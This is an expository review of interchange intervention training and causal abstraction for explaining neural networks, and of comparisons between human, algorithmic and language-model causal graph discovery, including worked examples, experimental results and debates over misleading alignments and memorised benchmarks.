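Each training step uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. The causal model runs on the base, except that one variable V takes the value it has on the source, and the result becomes the training label. The network also runs on the base, except that the part assigned to V takes the state it has on the source. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the label. Over all pairs of inputs, the loss is

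Σ ℓ( C(b, V ← s), N(b, Π(V) ← s) )

Here C is the output of the causal model, N is the output of the network, Π(V) is the part of the network assigned to V, and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the label. The gradient passes back through both runs, so training on a single swap can change how the network processes both the base and the source. Researchers can add this loss to the ordinary training loss.

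The corresponding test score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model produce the same output. With n possible inputs, there are n² ordered pairs for each variable, so in practice researchers test a random sample.

If the causal model and the network agree on every pair, the model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing a variable in the model has the same effect on the output as changing the part of the network assigned to it. A loss of zero guarantees agreement on every pair in the sum, because no term can be negative, so every term must be zero. It does not guarantee agreement on inputs left out of training.

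Some swaps are too easy to be informative. In the health example, age and food habits affect mobility only through health, so replacing a person's health with someone else's always gives that other person's mobility. If a researcher assigned an entire layer of the network to health, swapping the layer would always give the other person's output too, so any accurate network would pass, whatever the layer represented. Assigning only part of the layer to health is a stricter test because the rest of the layer must then have no influence on the output, but that part could still represent mobility instead of health. A swap is more informative when the swapped variable must combine with others to determine the output.

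*Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an early language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The causal model came from a published account of how GPT-2 does this. In the unmodified model, swapping the variable nearest the output gave the predicted answer 99.5% of the time, while swapping an earlier variable did so only 64.5% of the time. Extra training that concentrated the behaviour in a smaller part of the network raised the 64.5% to 93.0% and left the 99.5% unchanged.

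### Right on every input, wrong on six swaps

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "and". It has two inputs, with 1 for True and 0 for False, and two internal neurons:

- h₁ = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
- h₂ = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input

The network answers True if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Answer |
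|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The network answers correctly on all four inputs. In the causal model, V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is True if both are True. The alignment assigns V₁ to h₁ and V₂ to h₂. Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps in total. The network gives the right answer on 26 of them, or 81.25%.

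In all six failures, the causal model gives True and the network gives False. For example, suppose the base is (False, True) and h₁ comes from the source (True, False). V₁ and V₂ are then both True, but the network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05. When both inputs are True, the sum passes the threshold only because each neuron gets an extra 0.05 from the other neuron's input, and a swap can remove these contributions. No ordinary input produces this combination of states, so no ordinary training example could expose the fault.

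One training step on this swap repairs the network. The published weights match a step with logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The network gives True a probability of about 49%, which is 0.51 short of the label, so the step adds 0.051 to the bias and similar or smaller amounts to the weights involved:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First input → h₁ | 0.45 | 0.501 |
| Second input → h₂ | 0.5 | 0.551 |
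| h₁ → output | 1 | 1.023 |
| h₂ → output | 1 | 1.026 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.949 |

The same swap now gives a sum of 0.13. The network passes all 32 swaps and still answers all four ordinary inputs correctly. Its loss is above zero because it gives the right answers with less than complete confidence. A causal model can therefore be an abstraction of a network before the loss reaches zero.

### Pointing at digits

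The first full experiment used pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer. It is the top-right digit if the top-left is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The causal model has a variable for each of the four digits and uses the top-left one to select the answer. Geiger and colleagues assigned these four variables to the four quadrants of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network.

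The training pictures never had 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test was whether the network could cope with digits in these unfamiliar places. Every version scored over 99% on the training pictures, but the test results were very different:

| Training | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
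| Ordinary, plus predicting each digit from its quadrant | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Swaps between matching quadrants only | 0.09% | 16.88% |
| Data augmentation from the causal model | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Swaps between any quadrants | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Swaps between any quadrants, plus predicting digits | 96.01% | 96.64% |

The second row is a form of multi-task training. It encourages each quadrant to contain information about its digit, but doesn't require the network to use that information in its answer.

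The third and fifth rows differ in whether the researchers used variable types. With types, a state from one quadrant can also go into another, because all four variables are digits. Without types, a swap can only move a top-right digit to the top right of another picture. No training picture had a 1 there, so no swap could put one there. The network trained without types reached 99.47% interchange accuracy on training pictures and 16.88% on test pictures, so a near-perfect match in training can guarantee little about the match on test pictures.

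Data augmentation makes the same kind of exchange before the picture enters the network. It copies a random quadrant of one picture into a random quadrant of another, and the causal model supplies the label. Because each digit variable depends on only one quadrant, swapping the pixels gives the same label as swapping the variable's value.

Most of the improvement therefore comes from labelled examples of combinations that the data lacked, and from knowing that a digit has the same meaning in every quadrant. A person with that knowledge could get from 0% to 90.90% without swapping the network's internal states. Swapping them adds 3 points, but the published table does not include the variation between runs needed to judge that difference. Augmentation also produced most of the desired internal structure, probably because image networks of this type keep information near where it came from.

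Augmentation can't always replace internal swaps. When two variables depend on the same inputs, there may be no input that gives both the required values, but an internal swap can still create that combination.

### Navigation and sentence pairs

In the second experiment, a network received a command and a map of a grid, and had to produce the actions that take an agent to the right object. The causal model extracts the object's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it, and works out the actions. The tests used combinations that were missing from training. For instance, training commands mentioned yellow circles and red squares, but never a yellow square. The figures are the share of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

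| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | Longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Predicting the variables | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Swaps | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

Swaps alone helped most with new sizes. Combining the two methods worked best throughout, but still usually failed on new directions and longer routes. Geiger and colleagues report no data augmentation for this task, so we can't tell how much of the gain would have come from extra labelled examples.

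The researchers did include augmentation in the third experiment, in which the language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. One example pairs "every baker happily eats some stale bread" with a sentence about an angry baker who doesn't eat some bread. The intermediate variable is the relation between the two verb phrases, which in this example is that happily eating stale bread entails eating bread. An earlier BERT model had reached about 90% accuracy on this dataset. With swaps, accuracy and interchange accuracy were both close to 100%, provided the researchers assigned the variable to the sixth layer or a later one.

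Augmentation also made BERT's answers almost perfect, but its interchange accuracy stayed very low, so the network was computing the right answers in some other way. Augmentation would have been enough for accuracy alone on this task, but the swaps were necessary to make the network compute the answer through the chosen variable.

The causal model doesn't specify where in the network a variable should go, and the choice matters. Late layers worked for the sentences, but Geiger and colleagues found that layers near the output were ineffective for the digits. In the navigation task, both the alignment and the way they paired examples changed the results. These choices took trial and error, so a failed attempt may reflect a poor alignment rather than a poor causal model.

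### Letters, glucose and networks with known answers

Most language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard for them to spell or reverse a word. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, gave each letter its own set of 16 numbers inside the network. In one swap, the network is reversing the base "abc", and the numbers for its last letter are replaced with those for the first letter of "def". The network should then answer "dba" instead of "cba". As with the digits, letters can move between positions, so the network learns to represent a "d" in a way that works wherever it occurs.

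The training made models more reliable on unfamiliar chunks. Huang and colleagues handled each unfamiliar chunk by inserting the average internal state for each of its letters. The trained models did best on tasks that also require meaning and context, such as correcting a misspelling in a sentence. Models that read one letter at a time were still better at purely formal tasks, such as reversing a string.

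A medical application is more relevant to patients like Hans, but its results are more mixed. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) predicted blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Their causal model was a simulator with 13 equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. They built a network with one module per equation and connected the modules as in the causal graph. Because this network predicts glucose in a single step, they compressed the simulator's many time steps into one. That created cycles in the causal graph, which they removed by deleting some terms from the equations.

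On 30 simulated patients, with glucose values from this simplified simulator, the network trained with swaps had lower average errors at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes than the same network with ordinary training. The ranges overlapped, and the researchers considered the sample too small for a significance test. They also tried four networks with the full simulator, and none improved on every measure at every time. The best of these had a mean squared error of 1,521 at 120 minutes, compared with 1,207 and 1,081 for two earlier models, although those were tested on different patients.

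The swaps did help to locate problems. Because each swap concerns one variable, Esponera and Cinà could calculate the loss for each module separately. The loss was highest for the modules that represent glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin, so the network followed the simulator least well at those steps.

Other researchers use the method to make one network imitate another. *CAuSE* (2025) trains an explainer to mirror the internal steps of a classifier that combines different kinds of input, such as pictures and text. Esponera and Cinà also describe a 2024 framework by Gupta and colleagues that uses the method with known circuits (the internal steps behind a behaviour) to evaluate techniques for interpreting networks. For that purpose the researchers only need to know what the network computes, so the causal model doesn't have to describe anything in the world.

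### Can any network match any algorithm?

Interchange accuracy depends on the alignment as well as the network. The original "and" network failed six swaps when each variable had its own neuron. But we can combine the neurons into two new quantities:

- u₁ = (0.5h₁ − 0.05h₂) / 0.2225
- u₂ = (0.45h₂ − 0.05h₁) / 0.2225

These recover the two inputs exactly. If we swap u₁ and u₂ instead of h₁ and h₂, the network passes all 32 swaps without any change to its weights.

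Distributed alignment search, a later method, looks for such combinations automatically. It trains only the alignment, not the network. The alignment is usually a rotation that mixes the neurons of one layer. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain why this can be necessary, using an example of a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find separate groups of neurons for these steps in a trained network, but they found the steps after a rotation.

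*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes a practical drawback of distributed alignment search, which needs a causal model that a computer can run and a list of pairs whose answers after a swap are known in advance. The paper's alternative doesn't use such a list and performs about as well when both methods get the same data and training budget.

The main objection is that a sufficiently flexible alignment can itself perform the computation attributed to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an alignment can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that every layer has some state that would produce each possible output,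 and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The proof uses the fact that, if a layer's state identifies the input, the alignment can work out the input, calculate the variable and, after a swap, choose a state that leads to the required output. A perfect score is therefore not evidence of how the network normally reaches its answers.

Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, non-linear alignments scored over 80% even on networks with random weights. On the task of naming the person who receives something, non-linear alignments matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models couldn't do the task at all, so this result goes beyond the theorem. The scores of linear alignments followed the networks' progress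 in training more closely, but they too were sometimes higher than the network's own score on the task.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if we allow loose enough mappings. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new kinds of input or after further training. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear alignments helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

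Sutter and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. Their flexible alignment failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. It worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have exposed this failure. Both sides agree that generalisation matters, but they disagree about whether causal abstraction should count as a sufficient account of implementation before anyone has tested generalisation.

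Sutter and colleagues advise using linear alignments if there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against the complexity of the alignment. They have no principled rule for that trade-off. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to train a non-linear map on an unchanged language model. By Sutter and colleagues' argument, successful swaps with such a map are not enough to show how the model stores a feature.

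The objection is weaker against interchange intervention training, at least in the form that Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. They fixed the alignment to particular neurons before training, so the alignment could not perform computations that the network was supposed to learn. A flexible alignment could still mislead someone who used it to examine the trained network.

### Linear alignments can mislead too

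Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that restricting alignments to linear maps doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one direction in a language model layer's state distinguishes sentences about a man from sentences about a woman, and an unrelated direction makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear alignment can join the two into one feature. Swapping the joined feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model favour "are" over "is", as if it chose plural verbs for women. The researchers produced this effect in Pythia-1B, which has no such rule. They also proved that an invertible linear alignment of this kind exists whenever the two directions separate their cases clearly enough.

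Their more worrying example looks like a real discovery. People add 27 and 64 by carrying a one, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that language models do the same. If they do, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had not found such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but a slightly more flexible linear alignment found one that gave the predicted answers with high accuracy.

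The researchers then removed the two dimensions that this alignment used, and the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random dimensions had about the same effect. So the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add. This is strong evidence against the variable but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. In a further test, the same alignment method used the carry signal to change sums by amounts other than ten.

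Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that swaps create an illusion of understanding when they work through a direction the network normally leaves inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using an inactive direction doesn't by itself make an explanation false. That earlier dispute doesn't apply to the carry example, because its steering direction can be active in normal use. The problem with the carry example is that the two joined directions appear unrelated. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be right, and removing the supposed variable is a useful second test.

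### Following a false model

Even a perfect and genuine match shows only that the network follows the causal model it was given. In interchange intervention training, a researcher supplies this model and imposes it on the network, as Tomaszewski (2026) points out in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*. Esponera and Cinà warn that if the model contains incorrect knowledge, the network will learn that too. In their own experiment, for example, they knowingly deleted the terms for feedback between glucose and insulin, and the network became better at reproducing a simulator without that feedback. They suggest deliberately supplying wrong knowledge in future experiments to measure the damage.

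Ordinary data will expose some errors in a causal model. If good eating habits harm health in a doctor's model, the model's labels will conflict with the records of people of the same age, and the network can't fit both. Other errors cause no such conflict. In the task with two pairs of objects, one algorithm compares both pairs before combining the results, while another compares only the first pair in a separate step. Both always give the right answer, so the data can't determine which one the network should follow.

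The same can happen with a false model of patients. Suppose a doctor believes that age and food habits affect mobility, and that mobility determines health. With noise at its average, the true equations make mobility equal to ½ × health + 20, so the doctor's model would calculate health as 2 × (mobility − 20). A network trained to follow this model could predict average health correctly for every combination of age and food habits, and could pass every swap. But if a programme gave people scooters that added 40 points to their mobility, someone using the network's internal "mobility" state to estimate the effect would expect health to rise by 80 points. In the true model, health wouldn't change. A trial of the scooters would reveal the mistake, but the patient records and the interchange accuracy wouldn't.

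## Explanations from people compared with explanations from neural methods

A network trained to follow a person's causal model also learns that person's mistakes. How much this matters depends on whether people's models are better than the ones algorithms learn from data. Zečević and colleagues compared the two on four small examples and concluded that people were better judges of cause and effect. But the people and the algorithms had almost entirely different information, so the result is hard to interpret. Later work with language models, which, like people, can read the variables' names, helps explain the difference.

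### Nine questions for three graph learners

Zečević and colleagues ran NOTEARS, CGNN and DAG-GNN on data from each of the four examples: altitude and temperature at weather stations, the health example, the mileage a car has left, and the kidney stone treatments. They then applied their explanation rules to the learned models. The 2021 version of their paper lists these models' answers to nine why questions next to the answers from the true models. Kurt is a kidney stone patient whose "pre-condition" includes the size of his stone.

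| Question | Correct reason | NOTEARS | CGNN | DAG-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is it cold on the Matterhorn? | high altitude | match | match | no reason |
| Why is the Matterhorn high? | none | match | match | wrong reason |
| Why is Hans's mobility bad? | bad health, mostly due to age, although he eats well | wrong reason | wrong reason | no reason |
| Why is Hans old? | none | match | match | wrong reason |
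| Why does Hans eat well? | his age | match | no reason | wrong reason |
| Why is the car's remaining mileage low? | small car, bad driving style | adds "mostly" | no reason | match |
| Why is the car small? | none | match | wrong reason | match |
| Why did Kurt not recover? | mostly his pre-condition, although treated | partly wrong | no reason | no reason |
| Why did Kurt get treatment? | his pre-condition | no reason | match | no reason |
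| Exact matches | | 5 | 4 | 2 |

DAG-GNN did worse than a program that always replied "no causal explanation", which would match three of the nine correct answers. On the six questions that do have a causal explanation, NOTEARS and CGNN each matched two and DAG-GNN matched one. Some of the wrong answers are easy to reject, such as one from DAG-GNN's model that begins "Hans is old because of his good nutrition and bad mobility".

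The nine questions amount to fewer than nine independent tests because they cover only four graphs, and one wrong arrow can spoil several answers. NOTEARS, for example, reversed the arrow between Kurt's treatment and his pre-condition, so it got both questions about him wrong. Exact matching also counts nearly correct answers as wrong. For the car's mileage, NOTEARS found both causes and differed from the correct answer only by ranking one above the other.

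### What 22 people drew

Zečević and colleagues then gave 22 people a questionnaire about the same four examples. For each pair of variables, participants said whether one affects the other and, if so, which is the cause. If a variable had several causes, they also compared the causes' strengths. The variables appeared in random order so that the layout would not suggest an answer.

The researchers pooled the answers in two ways. The first takes the whole graph that the most participants drew. The second combines the most popular arrows, which can produce a graph that nobody drew. For example, if three people each draw a different pair of the three arrows in the kidney stone graph, each arrow gets two votes out of three, and the pooled graph contains all three arrows.

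Participants' graphs fell into a few clusters. Zečević and colleagues report that the explanations computed from these graphs were much closer to the correct ones than the graph learners' explanations were, but they describe the difference only in words and give no score for people on the nine questions. People's graphs varied more when an example had more variables, which the researchers attribute partly to difficulty and fatigue. Some of the increase would occur anyway, because two variables allow only 3 acyclic graphs and four allow 543.

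Individual answers were less reliable than the pooled ones. One participant considered only variables printed next to each other, and another indicated that ageing improves mobility. A third drew a sensible cycle in which treatment speeds up recovery and recovery then reduces treatment, but an acyclic graph can't express this. The wording also made some people appear to disagree when they didn't. Some took "pre-condition" to mean a long medical history and others how well the patient was, so they gave its effect on recovery opposite signs.

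Neither way of pooling can add an arrow that nobody drew, such as the one from pre-condition to treatment. The pooled graph therefore can't give the correct reason for Kurt's treatment, which CGNN found. But its explanation of why Kurt did not recover could still match the correct one exactly. The correct explanation mentions each cause only once, so it lists his pre-condition and his treatment as separate causes of the outcome and leaves out the arrow between them. An explanation can therefore closely match the correct one even when the graph is missing a confounder.

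### Names without data, data without names

The participants saw descriptions of the variables but no measurements, while the graph learners had measurements but could not use the variables' names. For altitude and temperature, this difference alone could explain the result. The measurements may fit both causal directions equally well, but anyone who knows what the words mean can rule out temperature causing altitude. The participants would not have had this advantage if they had seen the same numbers in columns labelled X and Y.

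The choice of examples also favoured people. Zečević and colleagues picked everyday topics so that participants would not need expertise, and the health and mileage data came from artificial models. People who agreed with these models were partly agreeing with the researchers' common sense. The kidney stone data came from real patients, and common sense was not enough to identify the most important arrow.

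The algorithms ran without any tuning, which Zečević and colleagues note is probably important for CGNN. The comparison shows that people can supply causal directions that these learners failed to find, but not that people reason better about causes, because the people and the algorithms had different information.

### Importance scores for Hans

Zečević and colleagues also tested a neural method that explains predictions without learning a graph. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, measure a feature's importance by how much a predictor's error rises when the feature is removed. In practice, "removed" means replaced by zero or by its average. Each feature's score is its share of the total:

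score of feature i = (error without i − error with all features) / sum of these differences over all features

Calculating the scores this way requires the correct answer for each case, so Schwab and Karlen train a second neural network to estimate the scores from the features alone. They also train several such networks on random resamples of the data and use the spread of their estimates to measure uncertainty.

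For Hans's mobility, ten of these networks scored his age highest, his food habits second and his health lowest, although health is the only direct cause. The scores don't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones or show whether a feature raised or lowered the outcome.

A calculation shows why the sign disappears. Suppose a predictor uses the true *χSPN* equation to estimate Hans's health from his age (93.8) and food habits (58.8). His actual health score is 2.6.

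| Feature replaced by its average | Predicted health | Squared error | Rise in error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17.6 | 407 | | |
| Age | 45.4 | 1,832 | 1,424 | 70% |
| Food habits | −29.5 | 1,029 | 622 | 30% |

Replacing his age raises the prediction and replacing his food habits lowers it, but both changes move it further from the truth. Both features therefore get positive scores, although age harms his health and his diet improves it. A doctor who saw only "70% age, 30% food habits" could not tell that the diet was helping. The scores also don't indicate causal direction. If the predictor also used mobility, mobility would generally score highly because it helps predict health, even though it is an effect of health.

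Schwab and Karlen could reply that their method explains a predictor, not the world. They use the economist Clive Granger's definition, under which one variable causes another if leaving it out makes predictions worse. The definition assumes that the cause comes first and that no relevant variable is missing. Nobody can verify these assumptions from observational data about patients, but they hold for a program whose output depends only on its inputs. For the horse classifier, a high score for the source tag would be correct and useful.

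This reply answers the complaint about indirect causes. If a predictor uses age directly, its explanation should include age, even if age affects mobility only through health. The scores for Hans may even be evidence of a poor predictor. A predictor that used the true equation for mobility would ignore age and food habits once it had his health, so health would get the whole score. Either the predictor did not work this way or the networks explaining it were inaccurate. But the scores' lack of a sign is still a weakness, because whether a feature raises or lowers the output is also a fact about the predictor.

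Zečević and colleagues also object that the ranking of features changed between patients. Some change is desirable, since a patient of average age with a terrible diet should get a higher score for diet. The word "mostly" in their own method can't reflect this. The swap in ranking they found between Hans and a patient with a fairly similar record is harder to justify.

### Which causal model an explanation should match

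Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that researchers disagree about explanation methods because they have no agreed ground truth, and that a causal model should provide it. The right model depends on the question. "Why are most successful applicants male?" requires a model of the world, while a question about a classifier's internal steps requires a model of the classifier. By this standard, the scores for Hans explain why the predictor gave its output, but not why Hans's mobility is bad.

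Karimi divides explanation into six questions. Two are about how data arise, two are about how a predictor works, and two are about why the predictor made a decision and what would have changed it. An answer counts as accurate and complete if it matches the answer from the true causal model. Since a full causal model determines all observations, interventions and counterfactuals, the true one is sufficient to answer all six questions. To prove that it is also necessary, Karimi assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the questions. Under this assumption, a false model answers at least one question wrongly.

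These definitions make the theorems nearly true by construction. Karimi denies that this makes them empty and compares the true model to the best possible classifier, which researchers rarely have but can use as a standard. The comparison is reasonable, but the necessity theorem is weaker than it may sound. It implies only that a false model fails on at least one question, which may not be the one a doctor asks. For example, a health model with the wrong amount of noise would still give the correct explanation for Hans, because that explanation uses only arrows, signs and a ranking.

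Karimi also concedes that the proposal replaces one hard problem with another, since finding the true causal model is at least as hard as explaining a prediction. Correlation-based scores may be enough for someone who only wants to detect a bias. The paper discusses the opposing view that structural causal models are too limited to represent human reasoning. People think about objects and forces, and ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, which is awkward to express with a fixed set of variables. This counts against treating people's survey answers as a direct reading of their mental models.

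### Asking language models for the arrows

Language models can propose causal graphs from variable names, so they can work from much the same information as the people in the survey had. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models on the four examples and two more. They asked about every ordered pair of variables, using five wordings.

On the health example, the average structural Hamming distance was 4.0 for GPT-3 and 6.2 for GPT-4. A graph with no arrows would score 4, so neither model did better than an empty graph. This is partly because of how the questions were worded. Three of the five, such as "Are X and Y causally related?", ask whether a link exists but not which way it points, whereas the people in the survey had to choose a direction. Both models are also early ones, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

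Newer prompts call for more specific judgments. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) has a language model rate, from −10 to 10, how strongly it believes that one variable is causally upstream of another. Indirect effects count, so the model doesn't have to decide, for example, whether age affects mobility directly. The model then reviews its ratings and can change the doubtful ones. Combining many such ratings helps less if they all come from models trained on similar text, because those models will share mistakes. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) lets a model answer that it is unsure or that a hidden confounder may link the two variables, which a yes-or-no question about an arrow doesn't allow.

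### Remembering facts and remembering the test

*Causal Parrots* is best known for its explanation of why language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly. Observations alone don't determine causal relationships, under the causal hierarchy theorem. But the text that language models learn from also states causal facts, such as that temperature falls with altitude. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model gives the right causal answer only when the training text contained the fact and repeating it reduced the training error. On this view, the model recites causal knowledge that people acquired. They acknowledge that proving the conjecture would require finding the relevant facts in the training data, which is hardly feasible.

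Some of Zečević and colleagues' own results suggest that models can do more than repeat their training text. When they supplied worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered every question about short causal chains, including chains of made-up things such as "Quab" and "Blaong", whose causes are unlikely to appear in any training text. But the questions gave the causal links, and GPT-4 only had to work out what followed from them, so the test measured deduction and not the ability to find causes. Zečević and colleagues also point out that the model may have copied the reasoning in the examples.

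A language model can still serve as an adviser even if the conjecture is right. Doctors also learned much of what they know from books, and a graph learner needs the direction of an arrow whether or not the source of that information can reason. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that a model that only remembers scientific facts could still fill in the known part of a new graph. Such a model would be less useful for relationships that nobody has written about, and it would repeat common errors along with the facts.

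Memory is a bigger problem for testing, because a model may have seen the answer graph. Srivastava and colleagues checked for this in models such as GPT-4. In one test, they gave the model only a benchmark's name and asked for its variables. In another, they gave it the name and the variables and asked for the arrows. The figures are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Graph | Variables, from the name alone | Arrows, from the name and variables |
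|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Alzheimer's (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column is strong evidence of memory, since reasoning could not reveal which variables a researcher had chosen. The second is more ambiguous, because a model might work out the arrows from sensible variable names. The Earthquake benchmark helps to settle this. It describes a burglar alarm and two neighbours, John and Mary, who may phone when it rings. The *Causal Parrots* experiment used the variables without the benchmark's name, and GPT-4 replied that it could not know whether John or Mary would call. Srivastava and colleagues used the benchmark's name and got every arrow.

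A fairer test used four graphs that groups of experts had built in studies published after the models' training data ended. A method that prompts a language model to build the graph step by step scored 0.93 on the Asia graph but only 0.54 on the new Alzheimer's graph, with 11 variables and 19 arrows.

Memory may not explain the whole drop. The Alzheimer's graph combines the views of five experts and includes every arrow that at least two of them supported, so it may contain arrows that the other three left out. A language model that also left out such an arrow would lose points despite agreeing with the majority. The experts' individual graphs differed substantially, which also suggests that the consensus in the survey of 22 people came largely from its everyday examples.

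Other researchers have found less evidence of memorised benchmarks. In *DMCD* (2026), a language model drafts a graph from descriptions of the variables, and statistical tests then refine it. The model showed no retrievable knowledge of the benchmark papers when asked to complete sentences from them or to name the paper behind a set of variables. This makes verbatim recall less likely, but a model can absorb a paper's causal claims without being able to name the paper.

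### Names and data together

Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, compared graph learners and language models on the same five datasets, which have between 5 and 11 variables. They also built a method called LLM-CR that uses both names and data. Before the comparison, they gave the language models each dataset's name and paper title and asked them to list its variables. GPT-4o listed all 11 variables of the well-known protein dataset, so they left that dataset out of the main results. GPT-4o listed at most 4 variables correctly for any other dataset.

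The table shows F1 scores. The rows for the best learner and the best language model give the highest score on each dataset, so each row combines results from several methods.

| Method | Cerebral palsy | Gait | Coma | Milk filtering | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| DAG-GNN | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Best graph learner | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
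| GPT-4o, names only | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, names and descriptions | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Best language model | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| LLM-CR | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Two of the three learners in the 2021 comparison, NOTEARS and DAG-GNN, found almost no arrows here. GES, a 2002 search method that balances a graph's fit against its complexity, beat both on every dataset. The poor answers about Hans and the Matterhorn in 2021 may therefore reflect the choice of learners as much as the limits of data. With the best learner for each dataset, data and names are about equally informative on three of the five, but names are much better for Alzheimer's and data are much better for gait.

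Describing the variables also helped GPT-4o, whose score for milk filtering rose from 0.07 to 0.72 when it could read what each one meant. Its low score without descriptions resembles the trouble people had with the word "pre-condition". GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

LLM-CR starts by having GPT-4o write general rules for the dataset, for example that a patient's age can affect a clinical measurement but not the reverse. GPT-4o then judges each possible arrow ten times, and a label needs at least seven votes. A further check keeps an arrow only if GPT-4o can give a specific mechanism for it. Separately, GES learns a graph from the data. Arrows in both graphs stay, and each disputed arrow gets a score:

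0.40 × improvement in fit + 0.25 × non-linear dependence explained + 0.35 × GPT-4o's support

LLM-CR gives GPT-4o's support less weight when GPT-4o's repeated answers differ in meaning. It accepts a disputed arrow if the total is positive and the arrow creates no cycle. Finally, it reconsiders missing arrows that GPT-4o strongly supported.

On four of the datasets, LLM-CR clearly beat both kinds of method it combines. Srivastava and colleagues also improved results with a simpler hybrid. They used a language model's graph as a starting assumption for PC, the learner based on independence tests, and raised the score on their Alzheimer's graph from 0.54 to 0.67. (Batool and colleagues used a different Alzheimer's graph, so the scores aren't comparable.) When Batool and colleagues removed the general rules from LLM-CR, its Alzheimer's score fell from 0.88 to 0.57. Much of the gain therefore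 came from organising the language model's knowledge, not just from adding its output to the data.

LLM-CR did worse than GES alone on the gait data, scoring 0.68 against 0.79, even though it starts from the same GES graph. GPT-4o judged these variables poorly, and its support was enough to replace some correct arrows or add false ones. The method has no way to detect in advance on which datasets the language model should count for less. Repeating the question reveals when a model is inconsistent, but it doesn't catch errors the model makes every time.

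When the data favour neither direction, the language model's output determines which one is chosen. In the Gaussian example where X and Y have equal variance, the first two terms of the score are the same for both arrows, so only GPT-4o's support can separate them. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) opposes giving language models this role. Following that advice would avoid an error that further observations could not correct, but the direction would remain unknown until someone ran an experiment or found the answer elsewhere.
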